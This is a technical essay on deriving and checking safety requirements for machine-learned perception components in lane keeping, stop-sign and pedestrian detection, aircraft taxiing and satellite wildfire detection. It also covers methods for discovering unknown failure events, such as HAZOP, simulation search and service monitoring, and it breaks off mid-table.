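Using the template, Shahbeigi and colleagues write four component-level requirements for the detector. One applies the earlier 0.66-metre tolerance to each of the left and right markings. If the tracker takes the midpoint between the two, a single marking misplaced by 0.66 metres moves the calculated centre by only 0.33 metres. The centre moves by the full 0.66 metres only if both markings are misplaced by that much in the same direction, so the requirement is conservative.

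Another requirement covers false positives, such as road debris or scraps of old paint that the detector reports as lane markings. It sets a minimum length of 30 centimetres. Shahbeigi and colleagues take this to be the length of the shortest standard intermittent marking and expect to adjust it after testing. A third requires the detector to find the markings that matter for safety. The seriousness of these errors depends on context, and the researchers want domain experts to help judge it. They consider it more dangerous for the detector to invent a marking, miss one or place one too close than to place one too far away.

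The fourth requirement allows fewer than 94 consecutive frames in which the detector reports no marking. It counts false negatives and true negatives together because the tracker receives no marking in either case. Even a perfect detector could therefore violate the requirement, because on a road with no paint for 30 metres it would correctly report nothing for 94 frames. Improving the model can't solve that problem, so somebody has to keep the car off such roads or give it another way to find the lane.

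### Reconstructing the numbers

A developer cannot train a model directly against "no more than 143 consecutive frames", so Shahbeigi and colleagues translate the component's requirements into limits on the errors in single frames. They treat systematic failures separately, such as a gap in the training data that makes the detector fail every time it meets a certain road surface. Such a failure can persist with certainty until someone fixes it, so assigning it a probability does not help. Developers have to remove these failures, and they must go back through the safety process if they find any reproducible failure in validation.

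For errors that are only partly systematic, they assume that the failure probability grows by a factor of 1.05 with each frame. They require the cumulative probability over 143 frames to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, and conclude that the initial failure rate P must be below 0.027. The paper doesn't print the formula. The following reconstruction reproduces the result, and neither it nor the checks after it come from the paper:

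P × 1.05P × 1.05²P × … × 1.05¹⁴²P = P¹⁴³ × 1.05^(0+1+…+142) ≤ 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

The exponents add up to 10,153, and solving for P gives 0.027. But if the first frame fails with a probability of 0.027 and each later frame is 5% more likely to fail than the one before, the probability passes 1 at the 76th frame, which is impossible, and reaches about 28 by the 143rd.

The limit given by the formula is also almost independent of the safety target. If the team allowed the 143-frame failure to happen with certainty, replacing 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ with 1, the limit would rise only from 0.027 to 0.031. Nearly all of the result comes from the growth factor and the number of frames, so a tenfold change in the vehicle's tolerable risk would hardly affect the requirement on the model. A trace from the tolerable risk to that requirement would look complete on paper but carry very little information about safety.

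If the probability stops growing when it reaches 1, the same reasoning gives a much looser limit of about 0.24. That limit depends heavily on the growth factor, for which the paper gives no source. If the probability grows by 20% per frame instead of 5%, the limit falls to 0.07. A team could estimate the growth from recorded drives by counting how often an error in one frame follows an error in the frame before.

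The units also don't match, because the budgets for the vehicle and the perception system are per hour, while 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ is the probability for a stretch of 143 frames. An hour contains about 2,500 such stretches, so the hourly probability would be roughly 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, about 300 times the perception budget. Correcting this would lower the limit only from 0.027 to 0.026, again because the limit depends only weakly on the target.

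The limit on frames without a detection is simpler to reconstruct. If each frame has a probability P of producing no marking, and the frames are independent, then the probability of 94 in a row is P⁹⁴. Setting this to 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ gives P = 0.798, the figure in the paper. A detector could then report nothing in almost 80% of frames and still meet the target. Using the same assumption for the 143-frame limit would allow an error rate of 0.86. The paper instead assumes for that limit that errors become more likely from frame to frame, so the two limits rest on different assumptions about the same camera.

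### Errors that come in runs

It is rarely safe to assume that a detector's errors in consecutive video frames are independent. At 100 frames per second, the car moves 31 centimetres between frames, so whatever caused an error in one frame is usually still present in the next.

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, show that whether errors in different frames are independent can depend on their cause. In their example, a car waiting to turn left across traffic may misjudge an oncoming car's speed if it gets the position wrong in several frames. When rain causes the errors, they consider it reasonable to treat each error as independent, given that it is raining. When the oncoming car has an unusually reflective surface, the problem continues in every frame. They therefore calculate the probability of a dangerous sequence of errors separately for each condition, using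 a formula suited to that condition, and weight the results by how often each condition occurs.

Suppose every frame contains a marking, and a lane detector misses 1% of frames in ordinary light but 99% when the sun is low, which happens for 1% of the driving time. Its overall miss rate is about 0.02, below 0.027. If the misses were independent, the probability of 94 in a row would be around 10⁻¹⁶⁰. But the sun is low for 36 seconds in every hour, and during that time the detector has a 39% chance (0.99⁹⁴) of missing every frame in any given stretch of 94. The tracker would almost certainly exceed its extrapolation limit every hour.

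Some evidence from simulation suggests that the length of the gaps between detections matters. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulates a car following another vehicle with imperfect perception. The car avoids more collisions as the detection rate rises to about 75%, but higher rates make no further difference. Even with a low detection rate, it can avoid a collision if the gaps are short enough.

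Engineers can also put the length of the gap directly into the safety argument. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the method of Salay and colleagues to a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracker loses the stopped vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and a physics calculation shows that five more lead to a crash. A test team can search recorded video for fourteen misses in a row without first converting that limit into an average.

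Correlation also affects the tests. To allow for chance, Salay and colleagues add a margin to the measured error rate, using a standard formula for random samples. With 200 errors in 10,000 frames, the rate is 2%, and the margin for 99% confidence is about 0.4 percentage points. But 10,000 consecutive frames from the lane camera cover only 100 seconds of driving, perhaps on one road in the same weather and light. Such similar frames are not independent samples, so the formula would give a margin that is far too small.

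### From the component to the model

The 0.027 limit means the model must be right in at least 97.3% of frames. Yet Shahbeigi and colleagues require an accuracy of only 88.9%, which allows an error rate of 11.1%, about four times the limit they derived. They explain that they balanced the stricter figure against architectural mitigations and the results of offline validation.

Other parts of the car could well make up the difference. For example, a tracker could ignore a marking that suddenly jumps sideways. But the paper doesn't name the mitigations or estimate how much each contributes, and a threshold chosen partly from validation results may just reflect how well the model already performs.

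They also derive minimum values for recall (0.910) and precision (0.995) by exploring combinations of errors that satisfy both the 0.027 and the 0.798 limits. These thresholds keep the error rate below 0.027 if fewer than about 29% of frames contain a marking. On a well-painted highway, nearly every frame contains one, so a recall of 0.910 allows the detector to miss the marking in 9% of frames. Adding the permitted false positives can bring the total error rate to 9.4%. To stay within 0.027 on such a road, recall would have to be at least 0.973.

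The accuracy requirement of 0.889 is redundant because any detector that meets the recall and precision thresholds is right in at least 90.6% of frames, whatever the mixture of images.

The last model requirement is that the average mean squared error in the position of correctly detected markings must be below "0.66 m". Mean squared error averages the squares of the errors, so its unit is square metres. If the limit means 0.66 m², it allows a typical error of √0.66 = 0.81 metres, which exceeds the intended tolerance of 0.66 metres. That tolerance corresponds to a limit of 0.66², or 0.44 m². Even this limit would permit some large errors, because a detector that was two metres out in one image in ten and perfect in the rest would have a mean squared error of 0.4 m².

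| Model requirement | What the higher level needs | What the model requirement allows |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of at least 0.889 | Errors in at most 2.7% of frames | Errors in 11.1% |
| Recall above 0.910 | Missed markings in at most 2.7% of frames | Missed markings in 9% if every frame contains one |
| Mean squared error below 0.66 | Position within 0.66 metres | A typical error of 0.81 metres |
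| All of the above | No long runs of errors | Runs of any length, if the average is good enough |

The most serious gap is that the model requirements don't address runs of errors. The perception requirement is about how long an error lasts, but the model requirements are all averages over images, which don't depend on the order of the frames. The hypothetical detector that fails in low sun meets all of them, with 98% accuracy, 98% recall and no false positives.

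Shahbeigi and colleagues partly address this by dividing the operational design domain into "partial operational domains", such as sunshine or rain, which together cover the whole domain. They attach the model's requirements to each one. If low sun were one of these, the invented detector would fail its requirements there, with a recall of 1%. But engineers must first realise that low sun matters. They leave out features they consider irrelevant to the model, such as air temperature, and record the omission. When they discover a new relevant feature, they update the set.

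The case study also includes a table that links every model requirement to a higher-level one and to the paragraph that justifies it. The table makes gaps easy to find, but the links show only where each requirement came from. The requirements still need a satisfaction argument, which shows that meeting the model requirements satisfies the higher-level ones. This argument must state and account for any help from other components. For the lane detector, it would be simpler if a requirement limited the longest run of errors and was tested on continuous video from each condition.

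The lane study is a short conference paper that leaves the full derivations, the treatment of confidence and the comparison with FRET to later publications. The University of York's *Research papers* list, which has entries up to May 2026, includes the study but no title that appears to be the promised longer derivation. Some of the missing steps may have good explanations that haven't been published yet.

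### Stop signs and pedestrian crossings

A shorter derivation returns to the stop sign. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for the British standards body BSI, illustrates a specification on AI safety in road vehicles. The vehicle's safety analysis sets a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Dividing by the number of signs that the car expects to meet gives the acceptable chance of missing any one of them. The engineers then consider how many frames the decision software needs before it can trust a detection, and how far away the car must start to brake in bad road conditions. The results are:

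- The component shall detect stop signs on the car's path, in their correct location, in 95% of frames where a sign is within 80 metres.
- It shall place them within 1.2 metres of their true position.
- It shall not report a sign where none exists, with a figure of 99% per frame.

Hawkins doesn't give the permissible number of misses, so nobody can recalculate the 95%. What the figure means also depends on how the errors cluster. At 50 km/h, a car covers the last 80 metres in 5.8 seconds, or about 170 frames at 30 frames per second. If the detector misses 5% of the frames on each approach, it loses eight or nine of them and the car still stops. A detector that misses one sign in 20 completely and sees the others in every frame also scores 95%, but the car runs one stop sign in 20.

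The wording on false alarms is unclear, but presumably it allows them in at most 1% of frames. At that rate, one would occur about every three seconds, which is tolerable only if the decision software ignores isolated detections.

Hawkins combines all three requirements into a single one for the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This measure averages precision over different levels of recall, and counts a detection as correct only if its box overlaps the true box enough. A single score makes models easier to compare, but strength in one area can hide weakness in another. A detector with no false alarms that finds only 90% of stop signs would score 0.90 for that class but fail the 95% requirement. Hawkins says the developers must justify the threshold against all three requirements, including by converting the overlap of the boxes into metres. He also wants the model to maintain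 its score across different levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, damage and obstruction. He wants the developers to report any limits they find to the engineers responsible for the vehicle.

An earlier example deals better with runs of errors. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) starts from the requirement that the car stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. The detector must locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres and may miss each object in at most one frame in five. This limit applies to each object in a sequence of images, so good performance on other pedestrians can't make up for one that the detector misses in every frame. The limit would be clearer still if it specified every group of five consecutive frames. Otherwise, a team could read it as a 20% average over a long approach, which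 would allow all the misses to come at the end.

The detector must work at 50 metres because Gauerhof and colleagues assume that the car loses about 20 km/h per second and needs around 50 metres to stop from 60 km/h. Braking at that rate takes three seconds and only 25 metres. The other 25 metres would give the car another second and a half to process the images and decide, so the figure is defensible, but the explanation omits this step. Here, the extra distance happens to make the requirement safer than one based on braking alone.

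### Wildfires seen from orbit

A satellite system for detecting wildfires shows that some safety requirements may not need to be assigned to the ML component. *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) describes eight small satellites that look for fires, initially over Oregon. An onboard neural network examines the images and sends a short text alert to the ground, which is much faster than sending whole images. The hazards are that emergency services miss a fire or go to one that doesn't exist.

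| System requirement | Requirement on the ML component |
|---|---|
| Locate a fire within 200 metres | Mark no point 6 pixels or more outside the real fire |
| Alert the emergency services within 3 hours of the fire starting | None |
| Identify 95% of the active fires that the instrument captures | Identify 95% of fires above a labelling threshold |
| Raise no more false alarms than the current service, an average of 52 a month | No more than 52 false detections a month |

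For the location requirement, Hawkins and colleagues equate 6 pixels with 180 metres, just inside the system's limit. The size of the frame and the area it covers suggest that each pixel is only 12 to 15 metres wide, which would make 6 pixels less than 100 metres. With either figure, the component's requirement is stricter than the system's, as it should be.

The figures for missed fires and false alarms come from FIRMS, an existing fire alert service that misses 5% of fires. Hawkins and colleagues reason that false alarms become hazardous if they draw crews away from real fires or lead operators to ignore alerts. However, the figure of 52 false alarms a month is for the whole United States, and Hawkins and colleagues apply it unchanged to Oregon. Oregon could therefore receive as many false alarms as the entire country does now, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of matching the current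 service.

They assign the three-hour limit to the rest of the system because the time depends mainly on how often a satellite passes over and how quickly it can contact the ground. This is sensible, since the network's developers could do little to shorten that time.

It isn't quite complete, though, because the three hours begin when the fire starts. The component's requirements exclude fires smaller than 30 by 30 metres and those below a certain intensity, so a new fire may burn during several satellite passes before the network has to report it. The system requirement for 95% of active fires has no such exclusion. To preserve the three-hour limit's intent, the engineers would need to estimate how long a fire takes to grow to a size the component must detect, and subtract that from the time available for the satellites and the ground station.

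## Low-level events and how unknown ones are discovered

The lane detector's requirements cover only the failures that someone anticipated, so engineers also need ways to discover unknown ones.

### What counts as a low-level event

A low-level event is a fault, a wrong output or an unexpected behaviour inside a component, described before anyone has worked out its effect on the system. For example, a detector reporting a lane marking where there is none is a low-level event, whereas the car leaving its lane is a hazard. The Safety Critical Systems Club distinguishes the platform (the whole car), the architecture that connects and checks its computations, and the individual computations, such as classifying an image. Low-level events happen in the individual computations or in the hardware that runs them.

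Suppose the lane-keeping car reaches a skid mark that starts in its lane and curves towards the shoulder, and the detector reports the mark as a lane marking. The camera and computer are working, the code has no bugs, and the network is doing what it learned in training. Engineers investigating the error would have five terms to choose from:

| Term | Meaning | In the lane-keeping car |
|---|---|---|
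| Random hardware fault | A physical part fails at a moment nobody can predict | A memory cell flips and changes the position of a marking |
| Programming error | The code does something its programmer did not intend | The code swaps the left and right markings |
| Functional insufficiency | The intended design has a limit that can cause unsafe behaviour | The detector cannot reliably tell rubber from paint |
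| Triggering condition | A circumstance in the world exposes that limit | A skid mark curves out of the lane |
| Unintended learned behaviour | The network has learned a rule that nobody wanted | It treats any long streak on the road as a marking |

The last three apply together here. The network learned the wrong rule, so it can't distinguish rubber from paint, and the error appears when the car encounters a skid mark. The low-level event is the false marking in the detector's output. It may last a second, whereas the insufficiency remains until someone changes the design.

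The cause of a failure affects what engineers can calculate. IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, a drilling-industry glossary entry, explains that the rate of random failures may be predictable even though individual failures are not. The skid mark error is closer to a systematic failure, which recurs in the same conditions, so its frequency depends on how often cars encounter such marks.

Which standard applies depends on the cause of the hazard. ISO 26262 (ISO, 2018) covers systematic failures and random hardware failures. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers hazards from functional insufficiencies, which can lie in the specification or in the performance of the electronics and software. ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights* describes triggering conditions as specific conditions in a driving scenario that start a reaction by the system and may lead to a hazardous event.

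Low-level events and triggering conditions are easy to confuse. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020), a study for the US road safety regulator, includes among its "triggering events" the lane software perceiving other features, such as skid marks, as lane lines. It links this entry to three hazards, including departure from the lane. In the terms used here, the false perception is the low-level event and the skid mark is the triggering condition. Testers need to keep the two apart because they can create only the triggering condition directly, for example by painting a skid mark on a test track.

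A few experiments can distinguish between the possible causes. If the false marking disappears when engineers run the same image on a second computer, the first computer probably has a hardware fault. If it remains, they can run the same network in independently written software, which is unlikely to contain the same bug. They can then edit the image, as Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) did in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* for a simulated aircraft that mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline. When they covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft taxied correctly.

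Errors in the training data make it hard to separate human mistakes from learned behaviour. If people labelled skid marks as lane lines in the training images, the network learned to repeat their mistake. Labelling software can make similar mistakes. In *Runway vs. Taxiway*, Ganeriwala, Bhattacharyya and Alvarez (2025) adapted a program that labels taxiway markings so that it would work on runways, and found that it often labelled the horizon or other background features instead. A network trained on such labels could learn the error.

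### Three meanings of "unknown"

An event can be "previously unknown" to engineers in three ways:

- Nobody imagined it. Lutz and Mikulski, in *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, describe a spacecraft that had trouble determining its position because of an unexpected outflow of debris.
- Engineers knew about it but thought it could not happen here. The lane study leaves out air temperature as irrelevant to the detector. That is probably right on most days, but hot air shimmering above a road might distort distant markings.
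- Engineers knew that it happened but not what it would do. Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues, in *Case Study*, list skid marks among the things that can make a centreline harder to see. A team that knew this might test whether skid marks hide lines and never ask whether the detector mistakes them for lines.

Whether an event is unknown also depends on whose knowledge is meant. The manual for Toyota's RAV4 warns of asphalt repair marks and of objects or patterns that could be mistaken for lane lines. Toyota therefore knew of this limit, although many drivers have probably never read the warning.

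The draft of ISO 21448 that Becker and colleagues apply distinguishes "known-unsafe" from "unknown-unsafe" scenarios. This helps in planning tests, but "unknown" covers problems that need different remedies. Engineers who failed to imagine an event need new ideas, those who dismissed it need to re-examine their reasons, and those who misjudged its effect need an experiment. The methods below differ in which of these they provide.

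| Method | Never imagined | Thought impossible here | Effect unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure mode and effects analysis | Rarely | If analysts must justify each exclusion | If the effect is simple enough to work out on paper |
| Guide words | Sometimes, by prompting new ideas | If the team pursues unlikely answers | Partly |
| Search in simulation | Only if the simulator happens to include it | Only if the team leaves it in the search | Yes |
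| Testing by subdomain | Rarely | If the data come from real operation | Yes |
| Monitoring in service | If someone records the surprise | Yes | Yes, but only after exposure to the risk |

### Working from lists and guide words

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the parts of a system. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, a chip maker's glossary, defines a failure mode as the manner in which a device fails. For each part, the analysts usually:

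1. write down what it is supposed to do;
2. list its failure modes;
3. work out the effect of each on neighbouring parts and on the whole system;
4. list possible causes and any existing means of detection;
5. rank the results and decide what to change.

For the lane detector, the failure modes in step 2 might be a missed marking, a false one, and one placed too near or too far away. This short list covers many errors, including the one caused by the skid mark. But analysts would list the skid mark only in step 4, and only if they thought of it. FMEA suits a relay, which can stick open or closed, better than a network whose answer could be wrong for any of countless images. Analysts using FMEA also usually consider one failure at a time, so they can miss errors that need two conditions together.

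To add conditions to the analysis, Becker and colleagues first listed the known limits of each sensor and algorithm and derived triggering events from them. They then took a list of road, weather and traffic variables and asked how each might lead the system to issue an unsafe command. The results include ten events for the camera and seven for the lane software. They describe these lists as illustrative and incomplete.

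In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, a team divides the system into nodes and combines guide words such as "no", "less" or "early" with something that happens at each node. For example, "no" and "flow" give "no flow", and the team asks what could cause this and what it might lead to.

Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, adapted HAZOP to machine learning in a method they call HILLS. Their example is an underwater vehicle that uses a neural network to find its dock. They apply guide words at three levels:

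- At the system level, the nodes include the link from the camera to the network. "No action" there could mean a temporary loss of sensor data, which might send the vehicle on an erratic course. A separate acoustic guidance system is one remedy.
- At the lifecycle level, the nodes are steps in development, such as collecting and labelling data. "Wrong label" leads to poor accuracy, and one remedy is to check the labels.
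- At the inner level, the nodes are layers or blocks of layers inside the network. "Wrong extracting" might result from an unsuitable setting in a layer that picks out visual features.

Qi and colleagues gave some existing words new meanings. For example, "less" now refers to too little data instead of too little water. They also added "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" (for data altered by an attacker) and "incapable" (for data that nobody can label).

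For the skid mark, the lifecycle level looks the most promising. "Less data" could lead the team to ask which roads are missing from the training set, and "wrong label" could lead it to ask how the labellers treated skid marks. Somebody would still have to mention skid marks, because the guide words only prompt the questions. The inner level would probably help less. Its published entries concern settings such as the learning rate, which affect the network's performance in general, so reviewing them wouldn't reveal that the network had learned a particular rule about streaks.

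Qi and colleagues acknowledge that choosing guide words is subjective, and that their way of linking the levels works only in the ideal case where analysts have used identical words. They also say the analysis can stop before the inner level if the team has found and mitigated all hazards at the other levels. This rule is hard to apply because a team cannot know it has found every hazard. The paper shows that HILLS can produce sensible entries, but the researchers do not count how many of them an ordinary HAZOP would have missed.

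### Searching a simulator for failures

A computer can try thousands of situations without anyone having to imagine each one. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) was an early demonstration of this on an industrial system. It applied VerifAI, a toolkit for finding failures in systems with learned components, to TaxiNet, a Boeing research prototype. TaxiNet's neural network uses images from a camera on the aircraft's right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway's centreline and its angle to it. A conventional controller then uses these estimates to steer the aircraft.

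Boeing wanted the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. It gave the university team the network without revealing the training images, so the team did not know in advance where the gaps were. The search went as follows:

1. The team chose six things to vary: the aircraft's distance along the runway, its sideways position, its heading, the type of cloud, the amount of rain and the time of day.
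2. VerifAI picked a combination, and a flight simulator ran the aircraft for 30 seconds.
3. Software measured how close the aircraft came to breaking the requirement. Since it could start up to 8 metres from the centreline, it had 10 seconds to get within 1.5 metres and then had to stay there.
4. The team plotted the results against each condition, looked for patterns and designed further tests to confirm the causes.

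In more than 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met the requirement only 55.2% of the time and left the runway in 9.1% of runs. It did badly in dim early-morning light. It also veered off when it started about 1,350 to 1,500 metres along the runway, where another runway crosses and interrupts the markings.

A third pattern was harder to explain. Performance on clear afternoons rose and fell with the time of day. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it. They repeated the test with shadows switched off in the simulator, and the fluctuations disappeared. Replacing the network's estimates with the true position and angle also eliminated all the failures they retested, so the controller had not caused them.

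The team varied the clouds and the time of day, and the simulator drew the shadow automatically, although nobody had listed it as a condition to vary. A search can therefore find something its designers never considered, if the simulator includes it. But the team had to write extra software to draw a tyre mark, and they dropped the mark from the search because its effect was negligible. The tested version of TaxiNet is therefore not an example of a network that follows skid marks. The published tests of the retrained networks varied the same six conditions without a tyre mark, so they can't show whether retraining changed this.

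The team retrained the network in several ways:

| Network | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New random training scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| New scenes spread evenly over the conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra scenes near the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Fremont and colleagues note that the best version's 14% failure rate is still far too high for a real aircraft. The network trained with extra scenes near the crossing also did worse than the other retrained networks on the rest of the runway. In another experiment, they further trained the network that had an 82% success rate with extra images of the crossing, and its success rate fell to 73%. Fixing one low-level event can evidently create others, so engineers have to repeat the search after retraining.

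Random runs waste effort when failures are rare. Chakraborty and Bansal instead worked backwards from the failure, using another network for the same taxiing task:

1. They divided the aircraft's possible positions and headings into a grid of about a million points.
2. At each point, they generated the camera image and recorded how the network and controller would steer.
3. Starting from positions off the runway, they calculated which grid points would eventually lead there.
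4. They inspected the images from those points to find out what had gone wrong.

This took about 6.5 hours, compared with an estimated 67.5 days for simulating a run from every point. It exposed the confusion between the side marking and the centreline, which random simulation found only once every 145 runs on average. At that rate, a team that stopped after 145 random runs would have a 37% chance of missing it.

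Unexpectedly, the aircraft taxied safely past the side marking at night because the network could not detect it, but it left the runway elsewhere because the network could not detect the centreline either. The study covers one runway at two times of day. The grid also grows quickly with each added variable. For an indoor robot with five variables, the calculation took about 6.5 days.

Another approach is to look for learned rules inside the network. Kadron and colleagues recorded which neurons were active for 13,885 runway images and searched for activity patterns associated with right or wrong answers. They then highlighted the parts of the image that influenced those neurons. When the network was right, it appeared to use the gap between the aircraft's nose and the centreline. In one series of wrong answers, the highlighted area suggested that a blue line was interfering. A team could use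 this method to discover that its network responds to skid marks, but only if some of the images contain them.

### Testing each part of the operational domain

Testing by subdomain is a way to look for unknown events. Testers list the features that could affect the component, use them to divide the domain into parts like Shahbeigi and colleagues' "partial operational domains", collect data for each part, and investigate any part where performance drops.

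The taxiing study shows why dividing the domain by one feature at a time may not be enough. At 8 in the morning, TaxiNet did much worse under dark cloud than under a clear sky, but at 2 in the afternoon the reverse was true. Averaging the results for each type of weather over the day could have hidden both effects. The shadow caused trouble only on clear afternoons, so the team had to look at weather and time together.

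However, the number of images needed grows quickly as features are combined. In Hawkins and colleagues' road sign example, a team would need 300 independent images for each of the 16,856 combinations, or more than five million in total, to be 95% confident that the error rate in each is below 1%. Those images would still cover only the type of sign, time, weather and obstruction. Most teams will have to test pairs of features and concentrate on combinations that seem dangerous, so their own expectations will again influence what they test.

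### Surprises in service

Real operation includes conditions that neither the analysts nor the simulator supplied. Lutz and Mikulski studied 189 reports of critical anomalies on seven spacecraft launched between 1989 and 1999. Operators filed a report whenever the spacecraft behaved differently from what they expected, even if nothing had broken. Of the 189 anomalies, 44 led to changes in the flight software:

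| Response | Anomalies |
|---|---|
| Change to the code only | 15 |
| New requirement | 11 |
| Change to the design logic | 9 |
| Correction of an earlier software patch | 2 |
| Existing emergency command sent | 1 |
| Correction proposed but not made | 1 |
| Not yet classified | 5 |

Lutz and Mikulski were surprised that requirements changes so rarely resulted from incorrect requirements. In all 11 cases, the engineers added a missing requirement. Seven of the new requirements dealt with rare events, such as the debris or an unusual sequence that overfilled a message queue. The other four made the software compensate for hardware problems. For example, an antenna caused noise in nearby sensors, which led the spacecraft to reset components unnecessarily, so the engineers added a requirement that the software allow for the noise.

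The study did not involve machine learning, and 11 cases are too few for precise percentages. But it suggests that thorough development can still leave out requirements for rare events. Lutz and Mikulski doubted that the engineers could easily have adjusted their development process to prevent these changes.

Tests before launch can also reveal missing requirements. *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) examined 463 anomaly reports from testing two Mars rovers. Of the 218 that concerned flight software, 46 involved missing or incomplete requirements. Many came from interactions between components; for example, software needed to wait until a motor had finished its first movement.

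Sometimes testers reported correct software behaviour because they had misunderstood how the software should work. One tester expected a switched-off unit to reject commands, but it carried them out when it restarted. This matched the specification, so the team could have closed the report as a false alarm. Lutz and Mikulski argue that behaviour which surprises testers may later surprise operators, and recommend using such reports to improve documentation or training. The same practice would suit learned components, whose odd behaviour often breaks no written requirement. For instance, a car maker could review every time a driver steered against the lane-keeping system.

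Recent road tests have found several kinds of event in production cars. *OpenLKA* (2025), a dataset on lane-keeping systems, includes a case in which a car drifted more than a metre to the right in heavy rain before the system switched itself off. In another case, a lane line disappeared where the road widened, and the car swerved to the right. *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (2025) reports trouble with faded lines and with white markings on a white road. It also reports that some cars could not stay centred in sharp curves, possibly because of a safety limit on steering force or speed. If that explanation is right, the detector may have detected the lane correctly, and the insufficiency lay in the control system.

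A car could also monitor itself for problems, but a detector's own reports of difficulty are an unreliable signal. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026) compared the lane status that production cars display with the condition of the markings. Across all the systems, the status was "not detected" in about 30% of seconds when something obscured the markings and 20% when the markings were clear. On faded markings, Hyundai's figure rose from 14% to 23% and Honda's from 5% to 9%. But the study found no consistent rise across all the conditions that make markings harder to see. A "detected" status on a faded line may also be correct. Skid marks are harder for this kind of monitor to flag because the detector does find a line, so nothing triggers a report of a problem.

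Novelty detectors, which compare new inputs with the training data, have a related weakness. The National Academies explain that networks learn to represent only the aspects of an image that their training task requires. If the training images never required a network to distinguish rubber from paint, it may represent both in the same way, and the detector will then fail to flag a skid mark as new. The National Academies advise training on varied data, which helps but does not guarantee that the data include the variation that matters.

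Another option is to check the proposed lane lines independently. *Certified Control* (2021) tests their geometry and how well they match the image before the car relies on them. The check rejected a real line that had faded, and its designers think it might have accepted some false ones. A straight skid mark of about the right width could pass both tests. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) instead trains a second network to recognise images that make TaxiNet fail. This second network learned to flag misleading runway markings, but its training examples came from failures already found in simulation.

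### When to stop looking

No method can show that a list of low-level events is complete, but every team has to stop searching at some point. Coverage measures, such as the share of weather and lighting combinations tested, help teams find neglected areas. However, a team can test every combination on its list and still miss an event that depends on a factor the list leaves out.

The same limit applies to estimates of failure probability. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) tested a network that finds runways during landing. The researchers varied the angle of approach and the distance to the runway, and specified how likely each value was. An estimate from such a test could be very accurate for those two variables, but it would not account for tyre marks.

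If new kinds of failure keep appearing, the team should continue testing. Once they become rare, the team can use the Good–Turing estimate to approximate the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of tests. For example, if 4,000 runs reveal 12 kinds of failure, four of them seen only once, the chance that the next run will reveal a new kind is about 4 in 4,000, or 0.1%.

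The estimate assumes that the tests are random samples of the conditions in which the system will operate. Searches that learn from earlier failures break this assumption. In one of Fremont and colleagues' experiments, an adaptive search ended up placing about 99% of its starting positions near the crossing or at the start of the runway. It was good at producing more examples of known failures, but finding no new kinds of failure would have been weak evidence that none existed, because the search had almost stopped testing other positions.

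Teams can apply a similar idea on paper by having two groups list events independently. If one finds 20 events, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The groups have found 25 between them, so about five remain. The calculation assumes that all events are equally easy to find. But both groups will tend to find the obvious events and miss the obscure ones, which makes the estimate too low.

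Testing can also miss most rare events when there are many different ones. If 1,000 different events each occur on average once in a million hours of driving, one of them will occur about every 1,000 hours, which could be a serious risk. A team that tests for 10,000 hours will find about ten. If it fixes them all, about 990 remain and the risk falls by only about 1%, even if the tests covered every listed condition perfectly. A team that tests for only 1,000 hours has a 37% chance of seeing no events.

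It is therefore impractical to show by testing alone that a risk is very small. To show with 95% confidence that the lane-keeping car fails less than once in 100 million hours, a team would need about 300 million hours of driving without a failure. This would take 10,000 cars driving day and night more than three years, and a significant change to the network could make the earlier hours irrelevant.

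When a team should stop looking for new events depends on how much harm a missed one could do. If another system reliably catches the component's errors, the team might stop once different methods and independent analysts no longer find new kinds of event. If nothing else would prevent an error from causing a crash, that evidence is much too weak. The team would then do better to add protection that works without knowing the cause, such as a separate way of locating the edge of the road, than to keep extending the list. It should also keep its notes on events it considered and dismissed. Lutz and Mikulski found that such contingency studies can help engineers write the right requirement later, when one of those events occurs in service.

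## Tracing a low-level event up to a hazard

Suppose a test team reviews recorded drives of the stop-sign car and finds that the detector missed a sign on a westbound road at sunset. The car stopped anyway because its map contained the sign. The team now has to decide whether the miss matters, which depends on what else would have to go wrong before somebody got hurt.

### What a link has to contain

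A link between an event and a hazard needs an explanation, just as a link between two requirements needs a satisfaction argument. If the team recorded only a pair of reference numbers, such as "event 2041, hazard H3", an auditor could get from one document to the other but would not learn how a missed sign could send the car through a junction, or why it didn't that evening.

| Part of the link | For the missed stop sign |
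|---|---|
| Event | The detector reports no sign at any point in the approach |
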